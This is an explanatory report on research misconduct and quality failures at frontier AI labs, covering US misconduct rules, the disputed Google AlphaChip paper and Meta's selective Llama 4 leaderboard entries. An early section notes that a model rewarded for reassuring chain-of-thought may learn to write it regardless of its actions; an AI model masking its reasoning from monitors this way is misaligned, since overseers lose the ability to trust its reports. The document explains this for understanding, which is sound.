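# Research quality failures and misconduct in frontier AI labs

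## What counts as a research failure in an AI company

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They also do much of the research on what their models can do and how safe they are, and customers, governments and other scientists rely on what they publish. That research can go wrong through ordinary errors, such as a bug or a missed check, or because someone hides a bad result or continues a test after a warning. American agencies call the most serious failures research misconduct, but their rules cover federally funded research, and the labs fund most of their own.

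### From training run to press release

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Engineers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model (the grader) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers read these passages for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it should not. If the grader also scores the reasoning and rewards reassuring passages, the model may learn to write them regardless of what it goes on to do.

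Once a lab has built a model, it measures the model on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A leaderboard ranks models publicly by benchmark score or users' votes. A model's benchmark score also depends on how many attempts testers allow, which tools they supply, how much computing time they allocate and how they word the question. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can also raise a score because the model may be reproducing an answer from that data.

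An evaluation is any test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Before releasing a model, labs test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Staff often run the riskier evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. The lab then reports its tests in a system card, a document published with the model. Some results may also appear in a research paper, blog post or press release, and the lab decides which results go where.

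### The federal definition of misconduct

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000) sets a government-wide definition that limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fabrication means inventing data or results and putting them on record as real. Falsification means tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit; authorship disputes do not count unless they involve plagiarism. The "research record" includes progress reports, internal reports and talks as well as journal articles, so in principle it could include a system card.

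An agency can find misconduct only if the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so a false result alone is not enough. A preponderance of the evidence must also support the allegation, meaning it is more likely true than not. When asked whether such a serious charge should require "clear and convincing evidence", the Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the lower standard, answering that the public has even more at stake than the accused researcher.

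The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defined the three mental states when it revised its own version of the rules in 2024. People act intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly when they are aware of it, according to the National Law Review's *Research Misconduct*. Recklessness matters most for the cases below. The final definition is proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. HHS had first proposed "without proper caution despite a known risk", which is probably easier to prove than indifference.

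Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct, although an institution does not have to disprove them to make its case. Negligence is not misconduct either, but recklessness can be. The Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* distinguishes the two by whether the person knows that an act carries a large and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person knows this, while a negligent person does not but should.

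Many research practices fall short of misconduct but still make a result look better or more certain than it is. These are called questionable research practices, and machine-learning researchers have catalogued the ones in their own field. One is selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. For example, suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. A single run will usually score within about three percentage points of 70%. If the lab makes ten independent runs and publishes only the best, the published score will average about 75%, even though the lab has not improved the model or made up any data.

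Reporting only the best of ten runs may count as falsification rather than just a questionable practice. The Office of Science and Technology Policy treats an omission as falsification when it misleads the reader about the results, and a reader who takes the best run for a typical one has been misled. The accused lab's best defence would be that misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and that its competitors all publish their best run too. The Office wrote that it did not mean to ratify whatever a community accepts, but misconduct is still hard to establish in a field where loose practices are common.

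### Whose research the rules bind

The federal policy applies to research that agencies conduct, manage through contractors or support elsewhere. The Office listed industry alongside universities, so company laboratories are not exempt. Coverage depends on whether federal money pays for the work, and on what terms. Obligations arise only when an agency writes the policy into its own rules and awards.

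HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), whose requirements have all applied since 1 January 2026, covers organisations that apply for or receive Public Health Service money for biomedical or behavioural research. A lab that uses investors' money to train and test a model, then describes it in its own system card, has no such tie to federal funding. If an employee invented a score in that system card, no federal agency could open a misconduct case under these rules. The usual penalties would also have little effect, because the heaviest are losing a federal award and being barred from receiving more.

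Fraud and consumer protection laws still apply to company research, and a company can adopt the federal definition of research misconduct as its own policy. But a fraud claim typically requires that someone relied on a falsehood and lost something as a result, and research can be badly unsound without meeting that test.

Several frontier labs now take military money, which makes it harder to tell whether the federal definition of research misconduct applies to them. The Department of Defense's *Research Integrity and Misconduct* (2004), an instruction to the department's own components, uses that definition. The instruction also covers employees of outside organisations that receive Pentagon funds through contracts, grants "or other funding instruments", but only "under the terms of those instruments", so whether it covers a firm's staff depends on the firm's own agreement.

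The standard terms for Defense Department grants and cooperative agreements require all types of recipient, including for-profit firms, to comply with the department's 2004 instruction on research misconduct. The department added this requirement through a rule published in the Federal Register (2020), and a copy of the code at CustomsMobile still carried it in August 2026. The instruction also told officials to propose matching changes for procurement contracts and other transactions within 270 days, but the department's list of extra clauses for research contracts, *235.072 Additional contract clauses*, doesn't mention misconduct. It covers animal welfare, radio frequencies, acknowledgement of support, final reports and human subjects. The Energy Department's *935.071 Contract clause* requires a misconduct clause in contracts that involve research, and the Transportation Department's *1235.070-1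 Contract clause* requires one in all research and development contracts.

The Department of Defense announced OpenAI's 2025 award as a "prototype, other transaction agreement", which is neither a grant nor an ordinary contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reported that Anthropic, Google and xAI received the same kind of award. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, so standard clauses do not apply automatically. The Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions* lists the freedom to negotiate terms as an advantage. OpenAI's award draws on research and development funds, so the work seems to be the kind the 2004 instruction was meant to cover, but any duties the company owes the Pentagon on research misconduct depend on the agreement's written terms.

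Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the four companies' agreements with the Pentagon include a misconduct term. For The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), reporters obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the agreements through a lawsuit. Many of the documents were heavily redacted, and the article does not mention such a term. On the public evidence, the companies have no duty concerning misconduct by default, but a negotiated clause could have added one.

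Such a clause would cover only the work the Department of Defense funds, not the lab's public benchmark scores or system cards. The department also gives the first inquiry to the accused person's institution, so the lab would investigate itself unless the department stepped in, for instance because it judged the lab unable to be thorough and unbiased.

### Why the usual checks are weak

Academic science relies on peer review as well as misconduct rules. Journals send manuscripts to independent specialists before publishing them, whereas a company can post a system card directly on its website. Labs do submit some papers to journals and conferences. However, reviewers without access to the model can check the reasoning and presentation but have to trust the reported measurements.

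Replication, in which another group repeats the work, faces the same obstacle. It requires the data, code and model, and labs keep much of this secret, partly to protect their business and partly because some of it could be dangerous if others had it. Outsiders can query a released model, and independent testers rerun public benchmarks this way. They generally cannot repeat the training, which is too expensive even when the method is known, and they seldom see the logs or the unreleased version that the lab tested. If the lab later withdraws the model, outsiders can no longer rerun the benchmarks either.

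Universities that take federal research money must also have a procedure for complaints. Under the federal policy, the people who investigate an allegation should be separate from those who decide it, and informants who act in good faith should be protected. A private lab can set up a similar procedure, but these rules do not require one for research it funds itself. Without one, an employee who doubts a colleague's result may only be able to tell a manager whose product launch depends on it.

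Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She is right that the conflict exists, but it doesn't mean that any given report is false. Labs have also published failures that no outsider had found. These admissions are often the only detailed evidence available, and they carry weight because they come from the party with the most to lose, though the lab still chooses what to disclose and when.

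### Sloppy, reckless and compromised work

The legal category covers so little of this research that this report uses plainer terms for the cases. Sloppy work contains errors caused by weak procedure. Reckless work is work that researchers continue despite a known risk. Work is compromised when an interest, such as money, rivalry or a funder's wishes, has distorted the result or the decision to publish it.

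A lab can be sloppy while acting in good faith. Suppose an engineer copies a folder of practice questions into the training data without noticing that fifty of them come from a benchmark. Nobody runs the routine search for overlap, and the lab publishes an inflated score on that benchmark.

Now suppose a colleague warns the team leader the day before the announcement that the folder probably contains benchmark questions and that a check would take two days. If the leader publishes without checking, that is reckless, even if the folder turns out to be clean.

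In a third version, the team does run the check, and the clean score is six points lower. An executive keeps the old figure in the press release because a funding round closes that week. This case counts as compromised, and it would probably also be falsification if the research were federally funded.

The difference between sloppy and reckless work is what the people responsible knew when they went ahead. Work is compromised if the result, or its publication, would have been different had nobody stood to gain. A single case can be both reckless and compromised. Outsiders rarely have the evidence needed to establish either, such as messages, logs and dated warnings. If there is no sign that anyone knew of the problem, "sloppy" is the most the evidence supports. A motive alone doesn't show that work was compromised, because a lab has a commercial interest in almost everything it publishes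 about its models.

This report also uses "reckless" more broadly than the federal rules do. HHS defines the word in terms of a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A team that continues an experiment after learning that it might damage someone else's computers is reckless in the ordinary sense, but it may still report every result truthfully and commit no research misconduct under those rules.

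How firmly these terms can be applied depends on whether there is an allegation, an admission or a finding. In the cases that follow, an allegation is a claim that the accused party has not accepted and no competent body has confirmed. An admission is an acknowledgement by the lab or researcher, and it covers only the facts acknowledged. A company that admits an error, for example, has not admitted a motive. A finding is the conclusion of a court, agency, university, journal or similar body that examined the evidence and had the authority to decide. An outside scientist's measurements may strongly support an allegation, but they do not make it a finding.

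## Google's chip-design paper and the allegation of fraud

In June 2021 *Nature* published a paper by Google researchers on an AI system that arranges the components of a computer chip. They reported that it matched or beat human engineers and took hours rather than months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and has used it in several generations of its own AI processors. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineering manager who had disputed the results before publication, lost his job in March 2022 and sued, alleging fraud. The lead authors deny any misconduct, and *Nature* let the paper stand after an investigation. Outsiders still cannot rerun the original experiments, because Google has not released the chip designs it used.

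### The placement problem and Google's method

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit. A block holds up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and a great many small ones called standard cells, which do the logic. The netlist records which components must be wired together. Macro placement means choosing where each macro goes. A bad placement makes wires longer, which wastes power and slows signals, or crowds too many wires into one spot to fit. In the disputed *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) wrote that a designer can wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate one layout and may repeat the cycle for months.

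They turned the task into a kind of board game and trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. Software first groups the standard cells into clusters and lays a grid over the block. The network takes in the netlist, the sizes of the components and the positions of the macros already down, and gives each free grid cell a probability. It places one macro, then the next, until none are left. A separate routine then settles the clusters of standard cells around the macros, treating the wires roughly as springs. Only at this point does the network receive a score:

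R = −W − λC − γD

Here W is the estimated wire length, C is congestion (how crowded the wiring would be) and D is density (how tightly the components are packed). The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the paper. The usual estimate of wire length for each set of points to be connected is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them.

Engineers call the same sum with its signs reversed the proxy cost because it stands in for the qualities they want, such as speed and low power, which take far longer to measure. The proxy cost has no term for timing.

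The researchers also pre-trained the network on up to 20 other blocks for 48 hours before training it on the new block for up to six hours. They said this pre-training distinguished their method from older software, which starts afresh on every chip.

### What the paper claimed and what it left out

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that their layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main evidence was a comparison with human designers and RePlAce, an academic placement program, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). On all five blocks, the new method had the smallest worst-case timing violation, which is how late the slowest signal arrives. But the human layouts did better on three of the five when the delays of all late signals were added up. On one of those three, the total was 98 nanoseconds for the human layout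 and 170 for Google's, which weakens the claim of comparable results.

The authors did not release the TPU blocks or state the number and sizes of the macros in each. Their paper promised the code "upon reasonable request", but Google did not publish it until January 2022, seven months after the paper appeared. Two parts, including the one that computes the proxy cost, were released only as compiled programs, without readable source code. Google released the pre-trained network in August 2024. In *The False Dawn*, a critical review of the affair, Markov (2023) reports, citing *Nature*'s peer-review file, that the journal had accepted the paper on condition that the authors release code and data.

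Google's paper also left out a step. Before the network placed anything, Google's software used a rough layout produced by a commercial tool from the chip-design company Synopsys to adjust the clusters of standard cells. The lead authors later confirmed this and said the step made no practical difference.

### The critics' experiments

The first critical study came from inside Google. In "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 manuscript, Chatterjee, Markov and four colleagues compared the new method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing makes thousands of random changes to a starting layout. It keeps the improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The *Nature* authors had also used annealing as a baseline, but the internal team thought that version was weak. It could swap, shift and mirror macros. The team added move and shuffle operations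 and a better starting layout.

The team tested improved annealing and Google's reinforcement learning method on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, giving both the same computing power. Markov writes that annealing usually produced better placements in less time. On one IBM circuit, the wiring measured 44.1 units with Google's method and 27.5 with RePlAce. Unlike any later critic, the team could use Google's internal code and designs.

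Google refused to let them publish. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, the fullest reply from the *Nature* paper's side, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote an internal committee that found the draft's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which their method beat the improved simulated annealing. Neither the results of those scripts nor the TPU blocks are public, so outsiders can't tell which team ran the method properly.

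Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, made the second attempt. Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary on it. His group took Google's public code, rebuilt the parts Google had released only in compiled form, and tested it on public designs. In their 2023 results, Cadence's commercial placer came first, annealing second and Google's code third. For a processor design called BlackParrot, Google's code ran for about 50 hours, annealing for 12.5 hours and Cadence's tool for 20 minutes.

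Markov did no new experiments. *The False Dawn* compares these two studies and argues that they confirm each other, but the two groups have some ties. Markov co-wrote the first study, and Kahng, who once supervised Markov's doctorate, also helped to create RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of hiding his co-authorship of the first study and his job at Synopsys in the version that appeared in a computing magazine in November 2024. An April 2024 version states both, though it mentions the co-authorship only near the end.

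Communications of the ACM had already covered the dispute in *Updates Spark Uproar*, in which the computer scientist Patrick Madden compared average wire lengths over 18 chips. Annealing's were 1.17 times as long as RePlAce's, and those from Google's method were 1.35 times as long. Madden took the Google figure from the San Diego group's runs, so it adds no independent evidence. A 2023 contest in macro placement is a little more informative. Nineteen teams entered, and the top six used traditional methods without machine learning. However, Google did not enter, and the scoring penalised slow programs, which would have hurt AlphaChip whatever the quality of its layouts.

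### Google's objections and the second round of tests

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego group had not tested Google's method at all. They wrote that leaving out pre-training was like judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also objected to the group's computing power, training time and outdated test chips.

These complaints about the 2023 experiments were reasonable. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since redone the work with most of those complaints in mind. They first posted their study in 2023, and a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted the rewritten version in December 2025.

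| Google's objection to the 2023 tests | What the San Diego group did next | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024 | Whether more or better-matched practice blocks would help |
| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Raised the processes to 256 and kept 8 processors | Whether 16 processors would give better layouts |
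| Training stopped too early | Doubled the rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated failed runs | Why identical runs sometimes succeed and sometimes fail |
| Chips made with old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, one of them Google's own | Whether the results carry over to Google's private TPU blocks |
| A commercial rival newer than the paper | Added a 2019 version of Cadence's tool on one design | Little |

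On computing power, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Google's own team recommended the eight-processor set-up and found that extra collecting processes mainly save time. The team tested no more than eight processors, so the paper doesn't rule out a gain from sixteen. A better reason to trust the new runs is that Cheng and colleagues got a lower proxy cost from AlphaChip than Google had reported on Ariane, the one 7-nanometre design that Google has made public.

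For the same design, with weights of 0.5 on congestion and density, AlphaChip's layout had a cost of 0.092 + 0.5 × 0.829 + 0.5 × 0.509, or 0.761. Google's reference figure was 0.787. Annealing did slightly better than both, at 0.750, and took 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 55 hours on hundreds of threads plus the eight graphics processors.

The group's main comparison covered three other designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and some version of Google's method had the lowest in the other three. Cadence's tool produced the shortest finished wiring in eight of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the finished-chip measures in five of six cases. Cheng and colleagues say that AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations than annealing in six of the nine cases, but in their own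 table annealing had the smaller total in at least four.

Google's objection about the newer commercial tool also has little force, because the 2019 Cadence software, which was on sale before Google's first preprint, produced wiring about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's on the 7-nanometre test. Its timing violations were somewhat larger.

The evidence on pre-training is more mixed. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that a pre-trained network finished learning Ariane more than 30 hours sooner than an untrained one. In the San Diego tests, the two took about equally long on Ariane. But on an enlarged version with 532 macros, the pre-trained network succeeded and the untrained one failed to learn at all. Pre-training can therefore help, although annealing still produced a better layout of the enlarged design in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189.

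The criticism that Google's method relied on an undisclosed starting layout from Synopsys software has weakened. In 2023 the San Diego group found that using a starting layout from another commercial tool, made by Cadence, improved wire length by up to 10%. This suggested that the Synopsys layout had contributed to results Google credited to its AI. Goldie and colleagues reported no loss of quality without the starting layout, but tested only one TPU block. Cheng and colleagues repeated the check with newer Google code and also found very little difference. Google's researchers should have described the step in 2021, but it probably doesn't explain their results.

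The two sides also agree that the proxy cost is only weakly linked to chip quality, but they disagree about whether that matters. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design and checked whether the ones with lower cost made better chips. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none, they found 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both timing measures. Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak link is normal in machine learning and still useful. That may be true for wire length, but it is hard to see how a network that optimises this cost could reliably improve timing, which was one of the paper's best results.

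Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the standard cells. The San Diego group left it out of the main comparison because they were testing the 2021 claims. They ran it separately and put the results online, but the journal's reviewers advised against including those results in the article. The published tests are therefore better evidence about the method in *Nature* than about whatever Google's chip designers use today.

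### Use in Google's own chips

Google's strongest argument is that it uses AlphaChip layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the Trillium TPU and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They say AlphaChip's lead over human designers has widened with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of the AlphaChip name, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, calls the layouts "superhuman".

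Markov suggests that Google may be using its own product out of loyalty, on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm. The authors call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the method. Their argument is more convincing, because a company is unlikely to handicap its main AI chip for the sake of a research paper. But the fact that the chips were manufactured shows only that the layouts were good enough to build. It doesn't show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks, and Google has published no block-by-block figures that would.

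Google did make such a comparison in private. In May 2020, according to Goldie and colleagues, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid them to publish the details. The design of the comparison was sound, but the result depends on how well Google's staff had set up the commercial tools, which was one of Chatterjee's complaints.

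### Chatterjee's objections and lawsuit

Chatterjee's team had the job of judging whether Google could sell the technology. He gives his side under oath in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023). He says his team circulated slides in the summer of 2020 concluding that commercial tools were "competitive" with Google's method and "can beat manual floorplans in cases". According to him, the researchers tuned their own method for each design but ran the commercial tools on default settings. He also says that more than a third of the runs with Cadence's tool crashed or failed to finish, and that the researchers counted these as wins for their method.

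If the slides contain this claim, it conflicts with the claim at the opening of the *Nature* paper that chip layout "has defied automation". It doesn't contradict the paper's table of results, which includes no commercial automatic placer. The word "competitive" also falls well short of showing that Google's method was worse.

The more serious charge is that the authors knew of the method's weaknesses and concealed them. Chatterjee alleges that a member of the research team told him in early 2020 that annealing was beating the new method, and that Goldie and Mirhoseini would not acknowledge it. He also alleges that the researchers withheld unfavourable facts from a chip-software firm, which he calls Company S, while Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal with it worth about $120 million. He quotes a September 2020 email in which his supervisor wrote that "what we have is not yet a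 universal win across blocks". By his account, Goldie replied that they had no evidence either way on whether the method worked beyond Google's AI chips, so it was safest to make no claim. Chatterjee takes this exchange as proof of concealment, but it could equally have been two people trying not to overclaim.

Google gave Chatterjee a written warning in April 2021 for, among other things, "making uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The paper came out two months later. In February 2022 he again urged the company to correct it, and on 23 March Google fired him. He says this happened after he said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn declaration that Google filed in the case, according to which he told an internal investigator that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion".

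In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss Chatterjee's claims of wrongful termination and retaliation, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The judge's ruling of 4 August let the case continue. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. A whistleblower can win such a case by showing that he had reasonable grounds for suspicion, so even a verdict for Chatterjee would not necessarily settle whether anyone committed fraud.

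### *Nature*'s investigation

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper, warning readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* reports that the next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his mind about the work. Google told the outlet that it had vetted the paper thoroughly and stood by it.

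The investigation ended in April 2024 after a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote a message from Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors, which gave more detail on the method and reported a test without the starting layout. A reader of Communications of the ACM objected that this test used a single new block, which was sparsely filled and had far less wiring than the blocks in the paper, so almost any layout might do well on it.

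This is the only decision an outside body has made on the paper itself, and it favored Google. It concerned whether the article needed correction, and it came before the San Diego group's stronger tests. Ziemelis has said of an unrelated scandal that a journal should leave possible misconduct to the researchers' own institution. In this case that institution is Google, which was by then defending itself against Chatterjee in court.

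### Why the question remains open

By the end of 2025, the scientific case against the 2021 claims had become fairly strong. As of that November, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction from outside Google, and simulated annealing has been competitive with AlphaChip's released network on public designs. Later researchers still build on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but says it learns inefficiently from its attempts.

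None of this establishes misconduct, which requires that someone distorted the record intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The authors may have believed their version of annealing was fair. Weak baselines are common in machine learning, and researchers tend to put more work into their own method than into the ones they compare it with. If Chatterjee is right about the warnings and the failed Cadence runs, the work was at least reckless in the sense used here, and the cloud deal would provide a motive. But his account is an allegation, and Google's sworn statements contradict it on the central point. The full slides, the emails and the logs of the 2020 experiments could show who is right.

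Google cannot clear the paper with results that nobody else can check. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM that "people cannot say the claims are wrong", but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Google did not provide any such results when the magazine asked for them.

Google could take part in a good benchmark without revealing its TPU designs. A neutral organiser could choose a set of new 7-nanometre designs and keep them hidden until the day of the test. Google would run AlphaChip with all the pre-training and computing power it wanted, the commercial vendors would set up their own tools, and others would enter layouts produced by annealing and by human designers. Because a finished placement is a list of coordinates, the organiser could put every entry through the same commercial software to measure wire length, power and timing.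 Each method would be run several times, and the computing power used would be reported beside each result. If AlphaChip won clearly, that would suggest the San Diego researchers had not used it well. If it lost, Google could still say that it does better on TPUs, and testing that claim would require the original five blocks or versions with the secrets removed.

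## Meta's Llama 4 and the choice of the best score

Outsiders could check Meta's claims about its Llama 4 models far more easily than Google's claims about chip design, because Meta let anyone download the models. Within days of the release in April 2025, they found that the version Meta had entered on LMArena, a popular public leaderboard, was not the version it had released. The entered version ranked second, and the released one later ranked 32nd. A team led by researchers at the AI company Cohere then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. This raised the wider question of how far to trust a score that a lab could pick from many.

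### Two versions of Maverick

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. LMArena turns millions of these "battles" into a score for each model. If two models have scores s₁ and s₂, the first should beat the second with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s₂ − s₁)/400))

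A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. With a ten-point lead it wins about 51%, so models with similar scores are hard to tell apart.

Meta released two models, Scout and the larger Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Technical snags had delayed the launch slightly, according to Huang and Palazzolo's *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system that the site first used.) The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this score put Maverick in second place.

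Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, which it entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and described as optimised for conversation. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Testers worked this out when the downloaded model behaved quite differently from the one on LMArena. *Llama 4*, in the research newsletter Interconnects, called the results "fake" and criticised Meta for withholding the model behind its main result.

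LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Small score differences separate many places on the list, so that rank doesn't make it a bad model. An independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis put Maverick one point behind OpenAI's GPT-4o.

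LMArena said Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also promised to change its rules, which had not expressly forbidden customised models (heise online).

### What Meta admitted and denied

Meta told The Verge that this was one of many custom versions it experiments with. A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and said company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the later stages of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, answered that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on outside services that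 were still setting up the models.

Al-Dahle's explanation can't account for the gap on LMArena, because Meta said it had entered a different model there. The anonymous charge remains unverified, and the gap doesn't support it, because LMArena's users write their own questions and there is no fixed test set for a lab to train on.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found his own company. He therefore no longer had much reason to protect Meta, or perhaps to be fair to it.

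LeCun's remark goes further than anything Meta said in April 2025, because he spoke of several benchmarks and the company had acknowledged a special version for only one. Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta "later admitted" using specialised versions to raise its scores, which is stronger than the company's statements at the time. The evidence that Meta did this on several benchmarks is mainly LeCun's own account.

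"Compromised" fits the mismatch on LMArena better than "sloppy" or "falsified". Meta wanted a strong launch, and if LeCun is right, the team chose its models to get higher scores. The work was not sloppy in the sense used here, because Meta's own label shows that its staff knew the models differed. It would be hard to call it falsification, since Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement.

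### Twenty-seven private versions

LMArena lets labs test unreleased models under false names and sends them the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied which labs used this option and what they gained from it. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the hidden models, they collected about 5,800 more battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded the models' answers to questions about their identity.

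*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models and 10 from Google on LMArena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. It found another 16 Meta models on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43, and no private models from academic labs. The count is imperfect because it relied on models' answers about who built them, which can be wrong, but LMArena didn't dispute the number in its published rebuttal. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

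The researchers never saw the private models' scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to choose its best result, but not that the 1417 was the best of the 27. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own complaint that its models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclose this in the paper.

### Why the best of many scores misleads

Suppose a lab enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1300. Each measured score will differ from 1300 by a random amount, because a different set of users votes on each variant. Suppose these errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), with standard deviation σ. Each score is then as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that all 27 are too low is 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million, so the highest score is almost certainly too high.

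The size of the overestimate depends on the number of variants. On average, the best score is 0.56σ above the true score with two variants, 1.54σ with ten, about 2.0σ with 27 and about 2.25σ with 50. Most of the increase comes from the first few variants. If the lab tested the winning variant again with new voters, its score would on average drop back to 1300.

The number of votes determines σ. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error of a model's win rate is √(0.25/3000), or about 0.9 percentage points. That is about 6.3 points on LMArena's scale, so the best of 27 equal variants would look about 13 points better than it is. With 1,000 votes, it would look about 22 points better.

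In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the test shows no real difference between them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that may publish the higher of two scores benefits even when the difference is due to chance.

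LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend entirely on how much spread between variants the researchers assumed. Its own simulation, which started from real battles, found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is believable.

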